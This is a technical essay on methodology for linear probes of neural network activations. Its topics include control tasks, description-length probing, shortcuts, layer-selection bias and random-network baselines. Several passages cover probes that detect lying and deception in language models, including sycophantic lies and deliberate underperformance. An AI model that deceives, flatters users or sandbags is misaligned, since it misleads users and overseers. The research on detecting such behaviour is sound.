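A ceiling based on label reliability can help explain a disappointing score. *Visual Affect Analysis* found that language models matched people's ratings of how pleasant an image was much better than their ratings of how arousing it was. People also agreed less about arousal. In one dataset, the average ratings of two halves of the raters correlated at only 0.69, so noisy labels might have explained the difference. But the best model reached only 56 to 68% of the ceiling for arousal, compared with at least 98% for pleasantness, and *Visual Affect Analysis* concludes that the model really is worse at arousal. The paper uses the split-half correlation itself as the ceiling, which is too low, so the model's true share for arousal is even smaller and the conclusion holds. The 98% is probably too high for the same reason.

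Suppose a probe recovers grammatical category with 85% accuracy. If the labels limit any probe to 86%, they account for nearly all of the 15-point shortfall, and a better probe could gain at most one point. If the limit is 99%, most of the shortfall has another cause, but the ceiling doesn't show whether that cause is the network, the probe or a shortage of training examples.

Nor does it explain the 85% that the probe got right. Even a probe that reached the ceiling might only be recognising individual words.

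## Training a probe on the representations it tests

A probe learns from a network's activations and then serves as evidence about what those activations contain, which can sound circular. The complaint covers four separate problems:

- The researcher may score the probe on the examples it learned from.
- The probe may learn the task itself, for example by memorising which words are nouns, so that its success reveals little about the network.
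- The researcher may build the training and test examples in the same way, so that a shortcut works on both.
- The researcher may choose the layer, the token position or the ridge penalty by looking at the score they report.

### Fitting any labels at all

A linear probe on activations with d numbers has d weights and an intercept. To reproduce labels of +1 or −1 exactly for d + 1 examples, it has to satisfy

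w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1 to d + 1

These are d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns. The equations have a solution for every possible labelling if the examples are in general position, which here means that the examples don't all lie on one flat surface of dimension d − 1. In a plane, for example, a straight line can divide three points in any way, provided they aren't in a row. This can fail with four points, since no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two.

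Each activation vector in Llama-2-13B has 5,120 numbers, so a linear probe can normally fit 5,121 examples perfectly even if their labels are coin tosses. On new examples, the same probe would be right only half the time on average. Testing on held-out examples therefore exposes this overfitting, as long as the examples are really new.

A probe can do well on sentences it has never seen by recognising words from its training examples. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets that researchers use to probe for grammar and meaning. In the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences with every word labelled by part of speech, they found that exact memorisation of the training examples could solve 97% of the test items. The figure was only 3% for a dataset about relations between pairs of nouns.

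### Control tasks and selectivity

The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates the danger with a toy network that sorts the words of a language with three parts of speech into two groups. If the activations also identify each word, a probe can learn from its labels how to split one of the groups in two, and so appear to find a distinction that the network doesn't make.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn this way. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn at roughly the real tags' frequencies. Each word keeps its tag in every sentence, in both training and testing, so if "cat" draws the adverb tag, it is always labeled an adverb.

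No network could have learned these random tags in advance, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
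| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, through a 10-number summary | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do about equally well on the real tags, but they differ greatly in how well they can memorise. Probes with hundreds of hidden units were common at the time, so many published accuracies came from probes that could have learned arbitrary tags nearly as well. The most popular way of restraining a probe was dropout, which randomly switches off some of its inputs during training, but it didn't reliably help.

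Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for grammatical dependency prediction, the task of predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. A neural network with one hidden layer predicted these made-up attachments slightly better than the real ones, 93.0% against 92.3%.

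Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which suggests that the first represents parts of speech better, but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so the probe may do better there only because it can identify the words more easily. Hewitt and Liang treat this as a reason to reconsider which layer represents parts of speech better. That caution seems right, because selectivity shows only what a probe could have memorised. A probe with 97.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 4.5 might still be relying entirely on grammatical information.

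The method extends to shortcuts other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

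### Should a probe be bad at memorising?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the question of whether the activations encode the structure or the probe has learned the task. They argue that there is no difference in terms of information, because a probe can only use information that the activations contain. The most accurate probe gives the best estimate of that information, so researchers shouldn't restrict the probe.

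They also object to the control task itself. Its best solution is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of learning a language. The random tags also remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same tag in every sentence.

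Their argument about information is sound, but researchers who restrict probes usually want to know how easily a simple function can extract the label, which selectivity measures crudely.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Selectivity would therefore rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. Results from ELMo support this criticism. The same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with the first layer's activations and 65.2% with the second's, so selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe.

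### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels, which it must transmit in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 1 bit when p is 0.5.

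The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the cost has to include the learning. In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without any probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until they reach the end. With K possible labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label, from the probe trained on all earlier blocks)

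where the sum runs over all labels after the first block. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with two possible labels, and the first block has 100 examples. If the probe then assigns 0.9 to every correct label, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.15, or about 237 bits. If it keeps guessing until it has seen 500 examples and only then reaches 0.9, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needed far more data.

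Another version directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Weights that need precise values take more bits, and training removes those that take more bits than they save in encoding the labels. On ELMo's first layer, a probe for real tags shrank from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to layers of 55 and 35, while the probe for random tags shrank only to 272 and 260.

| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (thousand bits) | Online code, random tags (thousand bits) |
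| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

For the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had a shorter code length with all ten.

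Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that description-length probes are inherently better than ordinary ones. Part of the case for them was that ordinary probes often do nearly as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one. But when Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the test items that a probe could get right by memorisation, ordinary linear probes also showed a clear difference between the two networks, which suggests that better test data can provide some of the benefits of a better measure.

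Description length has an advantage over selectivity because it doesn't penalise a probe merely for being able to memorise. But it can't detect a simple shortcut. If every false statement in a dataset contains the word "not", a probe needs very few examples to learn this, and the code will be short.

### Decoding a combination nobody needs

A simple probe can predict a label well on new examples even when the network has no apparent reason to compute that label. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments on 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated ones. The author put "Alice:" in front of half of all the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The label was whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a combination called exclusive or (XOR).

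If Llama-2-13B had one direction for "Alice" and another for "not", and the two didn't interact, the four kinds of statement would form the corners of a rectangle. The XOR label groups opposite corners together, so no linear probe could get more than three of the four kinds right, or 75%. The actual probes were almost perfect on the 600 held-out statements. The 2,400 training statements were few enough for a probe to fit any labels, but memorising them wouldn't have helped on the held-out ones.

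The probe no longer beat 75% when the author shuffled the model's weights, so high dimension alone didn't produce the result. In the comments, one reader suggests that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which would make the XOR a side effect. Another reader ran a similar test on a different model with product reviews, and got above 90% on the separate features but no more than 75% on their XOR, so the effect may depend on the model or the data.

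The shuffled network also showed how a random split can go wrong. Some of its probes scored below 50%, which shouldn't happen on new examples if there is nothing to learn. The explanation given in the discussion was that the dataset is small and balanced. Suppose it has five true and five false statements about India. If the training set gets all five true ones and three false ones, a probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true, and will then be wrong about the two remaining statements, which are false.

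The XOR results matter for probes of more natural concepts because a probe can pick up a combination without anyone noticing. Suppose one direction is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another has the same values for statements about geography but the opposite values for everything else. The two directions match on every statement about geography, so a probe trained only on those statements gives them equal weight if they vary equally. For a statement about chemistry, they cancel out, and the probe does no better than chance.

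In practice, probes often transfer at least partly to new topics. This makes sense if combinations vary less than the features they combine, as they did in the LessWrong experiments. If the second direction varied only 0.3 times as much, ridge regression would also give it 0.3 times the weight. The total for a true statement about chemistry would then be 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, which still has the right sign.

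### Test examples with the same shortcut

A held-out statement about geography wouldn't have revealed this problem, nor would held-out examples reveal any other shortcut that runs through a whole dataset. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. GPT-4o wrote the examples in pairs, following the structure of sentences from old books. In one ambition pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. The shared structure removes many shortcuts, but if GPT-4o tends to use "aim" to express ambition, it will do so in the test examples too.

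As one check, Abdelwahab and colleagues train a probe on random labels and score it on the real ones. They take a sharp drop in accuracy as evidence that the original probe relied on a meaningful link between activations and labels. But a probe trained on random labels should get about 50% of the real labels right, no matter how well it memorises or what shortcuts the data contain. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoids this weakness because each word has the same random tag in training and testing. Abdelwahab and colleagues also cut their probes to fewer than 80 parameters and still got good accuracy. That is better evidence against memorisation, but a probe for "aim" wouldn't need many parameters either.

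A test on a new topic can still contain the same shortcut as the training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish lies from honest answers about one of three subjects (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. With 12 facts in each subject, transfer was perfect at the best layers. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected the type of prompt rather than the lie.

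A much harder test uses a dataset built separately, with different prompts and a different reason for the model to say something false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception on new data. They had three language models play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. In the simpler version, the true answers come from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing the prompts. In the other version, both the true and false answers follow the character's prompt.

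They also built datasets to test specific shortcuts. In one, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets, so a probe that detects whether the answer follows the instruction will label the wrong answer true and the correct one false. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
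| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

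Most of the earlier probes look good in the first column, but two of those shown fall below chance when the prompt is the same. All those shown fall below chance when truth and obedience conflict, including the one with by far the most training data. The new probe did better because some of its training questions came with an order to answer incorrectly. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, as the paper says, but its 0.976 on the characters is a real success because it wasn't trained on any characters.

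A probe can score below chance and still have found something interesting about the model. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the statement fits the character the model is playing. A probe that tracks what the character believes would score badly by this definition.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind of truth transfer to others in the same Llama model. Probes scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they had learned from. They also transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The probe trained on statements from someone pretending to be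 dishonest scored about 0.28 on those five kinds of truth.

A single probe trained on all the datasets at once did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general directions for truth, and that training on one kind of example fails to find them. This result is a fair objection to treating failed transfer as proof that no general direction exists. But it doesn't show that the joint probe would detect another kind of lie, because the probe's training data included every kind in the test. Ying and colleagues also warn that new kinds of deception may escape even broadly trained probes.

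They could predict transfer almost perfectly from

wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × w_bᵀΣw_b)

where wₐ and w_b are the weights of probes trained on two datasets, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the weights. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, another probe whose outputs correlate with it should naturally do well too.

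In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to improve transfer by restricting which directions a probe can use. They used a language model to judge whether each principal component looked like a general sign of deception, based on the examples at both ends of the component. Using only the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap to a best-case probe on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance. The directions that ordinary probes relied on most seemed to reflect surface features of the training set.

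Researchers therefore need to measure transfer again for each new kind of data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a lie-detection competition that ranks entries by their average AUROC over ten held-out datasets. Future work would do better to follow this approach than to use a random split of one dataset.

### Choosing the layer by its score

A researcher with good held-out data can still misuse it by testing every layer on it and reporting the best score. Suppose a network has 32 layers and none contains anything a probe can use. With 100 balanced test examples, each layer's accuracy has a mean of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.05. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.60 on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual inflation is smaller, but also searching over token positions and ridge penalties can increase it.

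Nested selection removes this bias:

1. Divide the data into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. Use only the other four to choose the layer, token position and penalty, by training on some of them and validating on the rest.
3. Train the chosen probe on all four and score it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five scores.

The chosen layer may differ between rounds, so the average score estimates how well the whole procedure works. Researchers who want to make a claim about a specific layer, such as layer 14, have to fix that layer in advance. Examples that share a template or topic should stay in the same part of the data. With plenty of data, one validation set and one test set are enough. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate, picked the best on validation data and used only its test score.

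Hewitt and Liang were less strict. They used the same development set to choose the settings of their improved probes by selectivity and to report the selectivity of those probes. The set has about 40,000 words, so luck can't explain much of the rise in selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Luck matters more when layers have similar scores. Voita and Titov found that ELMo's first layer beat its second by 97.48% to 97.31% with one random starting point, and lost by 97.38% to 97.48% with another.

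Recent studies of truth probes have chosen layers in different ways. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33, the type of classifier and the way of averaging tokens by how well probes transferred among their five ordinary kinds of truth, so those transfer scores are slightly too high. They didn't use the sycophancy result to make these choices, so the choices can't have inflated it. Von Klinski and colleagues chose most layers using validation data from each probe's own training set. That method would have selected layers 4 and 5 for two earlier probes, so they used a separate role-play dataset to find better layers. One of these two probes still scored below chance when both answers had the same prompt.

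### What is different about predicting a brain

Most of the same complaints apply to encoding studies. Feghhi and colleagues fitted 1,600 weights per voxel to fewer than 400 sentences, and Schrimpf and colleagues reported the best layer of each model. Dismissing probes merely because they need training would mean dismissing encoding models too.

A voxel's response is a measurement of a separate system and might be unrelated to anything in the language model. But a person or program assigns a part-of-speech label from the same sentence that the network processes. Since the activations normally preserve that sentence, a successful probe shows only that the label is easy to extract.

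Labels for truth are a partial exception. You can't tell from the wording alone whether "The city of Turin is in Italy" is true, and a linear probe can't learn where Turin is from statements about other cities. If the probe correctly classifies statements about cities it wasn't trained on, and no shortcut explains its accuracy, the knowledge must come from the network.

Encoding studies can still be affected by shortcuts, even though their target is independent. The text affects both the brain and the language model, so sentence length can create a correlation between them, just as it can between activations and a label. Shortcuts are easier to test for in probing, because researchers can write examples in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer and immediately run the same network on them, while neuroscientists would have to scan people again.

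Probes can fail, so the origin of the labels doesn't make probing circular. One lie detector's AUROC dropped from 0.901 to 0.328 when the prompts changed. But the origin of the labels does make beating chance too weak a test, because a probe can predict parts of speech better than chance from nearly any network that processes a sentence.

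## Input features and untrained networks as baselines for probes

A harder test than beating chance is to run the same analysis on something that lacks the ability researchers want to attribute to the network, such as a classifier that only counts words or a copy of the network with random weights. If this baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence of that ability.

### Five rivals for a probe

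A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is the same in every sentence. It then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, each of which mixes in information from other tokens. Researchers can therefore test the embeddings without the blocks, or randomise one and keep the other. The usual baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Baseline | What it has to work with | What a probe rules out by beating it |
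| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance or majority class | How common each label is | The score comes from label frequencies |
| Classifier on surface features | Sentence length, position, word counts | The score comes from things anyone could count in the text |
| The network's own token embeddings | What training has stored about single tokens | The score comes from single tokens without context |
| Fully random network | The text and the network's design | The score needs no training |
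| Random blocks on trained embeddings | Trained embeddings, mixed at random | The score needs no training beyond the embeddings |

The first baseline matters most when labels are unbalanced. If 90% of the sentences in a test are in the present tense, a probe can get 90% of them right by always answering "present". In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) measured this baseline by training probes on random vectors, from which a probe can learn only how common each label is. They used ten standard tasks about English sentences and trained each probe 50 times. The average AUROC was about 0.50 on every task, which is chance level for AUROC no matter how unbalanced the labels are.

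They also trained probes on the average of each sentence's GloVe word vectors, which ignores word order. These probes had little more than a list of words to work with, but they still reached 0.95 at sorting sentences by their top-level grammatical structure, 0.86 at telling past from present tense and 0.81 at telling whether the subject was singular or plural. Similar scores from probes on a language model would therefore not be evidence that the model had combined the words into a structure.

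The averaged vectors failed when only word order mattered. They scored 0.50 at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They scored 0.55 at detecting whether two clauses had been swapped, which is significantly above chance. Swapping clauses doesn't change the average, so the 0.55 must come from a difference in which words the two groups of sentences contain. Even a weak baseline can reveal a small shortcut in a dataset.

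A fully random network can be a hard baseline to beat because random weights preserve much of the information in the text. Suppose every word has a random vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, the size of BERT's activations. The dot product of two such vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768 = 0.036, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular. If we add the vectors of a 20-word sentence, we can test whether it contains "awful" by taking the dot product of the sum with the vector for "awful". If the word occurs once, the result is 1 plus interference from the other 19 words, which has a standard deviation of √19 × 0.036 = 0.16. If it doesn't occur, the result is close to zero. A linear probe can therefore detect single words in the sum, and it can weight many of them at once to judge whether a film review is positive.

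The random blocks don't necessarily destroy this information, because each block in a transformer adds its output to its input.

### What a layer adds to its baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* that subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's, which they call baselined probing, can be badly misleading.

Suppose 90% of the words in a text have only one possible part of speech, and the other 10% are equally likely to have either of two. A probe on word embeddings gets 90% + 5% = 95% right. Suppose also that a layer perfectly encodes the part of speech of the ambiguous words and nothing about the others. A probe on that layer gets all the ambiguous words right and guesses the others correctly a fifth of the time, so its accuracy is 10% + 18% = 28%. Subtracting the embeddings' accuracy from the layer's gives −67 points, so the layer looks useless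 even though it contains exactly the information the embeddings lack.

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

conditional score = score(baseline and layer together) − score(baseline alone)

In the example, the layer and the baseline together get everything right, so the layer's conditional score is 100% − 95% = 5 points. This score is the counterpart of unique variance in an encoding model and has the same limitation, because it credits any information the two share to the baseline.

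Hewitt and colleagues measure the scores in bits. For a label Y, a permitted class of probes V and an input R, they define the remaining uncertainty as

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any probe in V can reach from R

and the conditional information as

I_V(layer → Y | baseline) = H_V(Y | baseline) − H_V(Y | baseline, layer)

If V contains every possible function, this becomes ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that no layer can have more of that than the text. If V is limited, a layer can have more than the text. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted document contains all the information about its topic that the original did, but a linear probe can't extract it until someone decrypts the document.

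They applied the method to ELMo, with its context-free word vectors as the baseline and linear probes as the permitted class:

| Label | Baselined, first layer | Baselined, second layer | Conditional, first layer | Conditional, second layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Type of grammatical dependency | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
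| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the first layer's lead over the second shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first layer scored higher in ordinary probing only because it makes words easier to identify. These figures suggest that this explains only about half of the lead.

The change was larger in RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 blocks. With baselined probing, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers. With conditional probing, the information that the embeddings lack persisted much deeper into the network, and only the information already in the embeddings faded. For named entities and sentiment, both methods gave the same trend across layers.

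In theory, the conditional score should never be lower than the baselined score. In the table, however, the conditional score for sentiment in the first layer is 0.17 and the baselined score is 0.18, probably because the extra inputs led to overfitting.

### One hundred random networks

Subtracting one random network's score doesn't account for how much scores vary across random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test that uses random networks in place of shuffled data. Researchers repeat the whole analysis on a set of random networks, count how many do at least as well as the trained one, and compute a p-value with the same formula as in a permutation test. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one. The paper tries the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each.

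For the first task, sentiment classification, the team averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews and trained linear probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. With 100 random networks and a 5% threshold, this means at least five random networks did as well as BERT at each layer. BERT's advantage did grow in the later layers.

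For the second task, the team trained probes to predict parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information is already available from the token embeddings and survives the random layers, so the result shows only that BERT's other layers add too little for the test to detect.

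The third task re-examined a well-known claim that language models represent where places are. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) describes ridge probes trained to predict latitude and longitude from Llama-2's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the models the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. On held-out places, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter one. A more flexible probe with 256 hidden units did only slightly better, at 0.90 and 0.93. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have basic ingredients of a world model.

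They acknowledged that the network might encode only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could then learn every country's coordinates from its training labels and put each place at the centre of its country, so the map would be in the probe, not the network.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, which would be 0.5 for random predictions. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe typically got the direction of a missing country right but not its exact position. They call this weak evidence that the network itself encodes location, since it might also have directions for larger regions.

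Their test addresses what the probe could have contributed to the result, while *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests what the place names could have contributed. The team used Pythia-160m, a much smaller model, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each name. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. They can help predict location because place names contain clues to it. For example, a place with "San" in its name is more likely to be in California or Latin America than in Norway. Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, using the standard deviation of the random networks' scores.

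A difference of 25 standard deviations is certainly real, but it isn't necessarily large. If the random networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.004, for example, the difference in R² would be only 0.10. The paper describes the trained layers' improvement over the random ones as slight.

The paper also takes the result as confirmation that the model eventually encodes location beyond what the embeddings contain, but beating random blocks doesn't show that. Since those blocks lose information, a trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat them and still be worse than the embeddings, which reach 0.45. To show that the trained blocks add something, researchers also have to compare them with the embeddings, preferably by conditional probing. The random blocks are usually the stronger baseline, but on this task the embeddings are.

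### When a trained network doesn't win

The sentiment result is the most striking of the three, but it may partly reflect a shortage of data. In each round, the probe fit 769 weights to only 900 sentences, so overfitting could have hidden a real advantage of the trained network. Hewitt and colleagues found that ELMo's layers added information about sentiment beyond what the word vectors provided, though they used a different network and different texts.

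Larger models may also differ more from their random versions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the raw coordinates of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, without training a probe, and repeats the search on a random version of each:

| Model | Trained score | Random score | Features scoring 0.75 or more in the random version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0 of 175 |
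| Gemma 3-4B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.68 | 11 of 175 |

The random versions score well above 0.50 but clearly below the trained ones. The paper attributes their scores to similarities between token embeddings that survive random projection, as in the example with "awful". A method that uses a few coordinates at a time extracts less information from a random network than a probe that can combine all of them, so the gap between random and trained networks might be smaller for probes.

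Probes can even do worse on a trained network than on a random one. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) trains image classifiers on data in which some of the labels are wrong, then probes their layers for the correct classes. When few labels were wrong, probes did better on the trained networks. With 80% of the labels wrong, one type of probe did better on the random network in three of the combinations of network and dataset. In those cases, training had made the correct classes harder to extract with that probe. A trained network that fails to beat a random one may therefore still contain the information, and may have learned a lot about something else.

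The right baseline also depends on the claim. Pythia's embeddings are part of the model, which learned them from text. The R² of 0.45 from these embeddings therefore supports the claim that Pythia has learned something about where places are, provided that embeddings with random values do worse. Researchers should subtract this score only if they claim that later layers work out locations from context. Subtracting it when testing the first claim would repeat the mistake of removing part of what they want to study.

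There are several ways to make a random network, and some give a stricter baseline than others. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on random versions of Pythia often got interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on the real model. They drew some of their random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and they also tested Pythia's actual weights from before training. The networks with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely, so they were the stricter baseline.

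Using a single random network as a baseline is risky because the scores may depend on its particular weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds strong biases in untrained transformers. In each layer, certain coordinates take the largest value unusually often across many random inputs. After training, a model's outputs still correlate slightly more with those of its own random initialization than with those of a different one. *The Signs Were Always There* uses only one set of random weights per model, so it can't show how much its random scores would vary from one set to another.

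*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other possible nulls, including networks with one random block, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. A random rotation is useless as a null for a ridge probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way leaves its predictions and penalty unchanged, so its score stays the same. Rotations are useful for testing claims about individual coordinates.

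### A model's own probabilities as the rival

Sometimes the most plausible rival explanation for a probe's success is that it detects something the network already computes to predict text. Language models assign probabilities to sentences, and ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so a probe that seems to detect grammaticality might detect only how probable a sentence is.

An ungrammatical sentence can be more common than a grammatical one. People often make mistakes like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", while a grammatical sentence with an unusual meaning may be much rarer.

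Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether a probe can do better than probability. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a damaged copy of each, if it was long enough, by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained linear probes on the activation at the last token to tell the originals from the copies. The rival score was the average log-probability per token,

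(1/T) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. They chose each probe's layer and penalty using held-out sentences of the same artificial kind, then tested it on three collections of sentences that linguists use to study grammaticality. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for Llama 3.1 8B, one of six models:

| Test | Log-probability | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLiMP, choosing the better of two similar sentences (accuracy) | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
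| BLiMP, ranking all sentences (AUROC) | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA (AUROC) | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (AUROC) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

Log-probability does fairly well when the two sentences differ by only a word or two, because everything else that affects probability is nearly the same in both. It does much worse at ranking unrelated sentences, where the probe has its largest advantage on BLiMP. On the closely matched pairs, the probe's advantage was smallest in OLMo-3-7B, at about one percentage point.

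Wang and colleagues then used pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Log-probability did better than the probe on these pairs. This is good evidence that the probe isn't just a more accurate measure of how odd a sentence is, because such a measure should have done better than log-probability here too. The probe's scores also had only a weak to moderate rank correlation with log-probability, from 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and the test.

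They also gave the probe log-probability as an input alongside the activations, and its scores did not consistently improve. In terms of conditional probing, the activations therefore add about 0.15 in AUROC to log-probability on BLiMP, while log-probability adds almost nothing to the activations. One reason is that the activations already contain much of the information in log-probability. Ridge probes could predict log-probability from the activations with an R² between 0.51 and 0.73.

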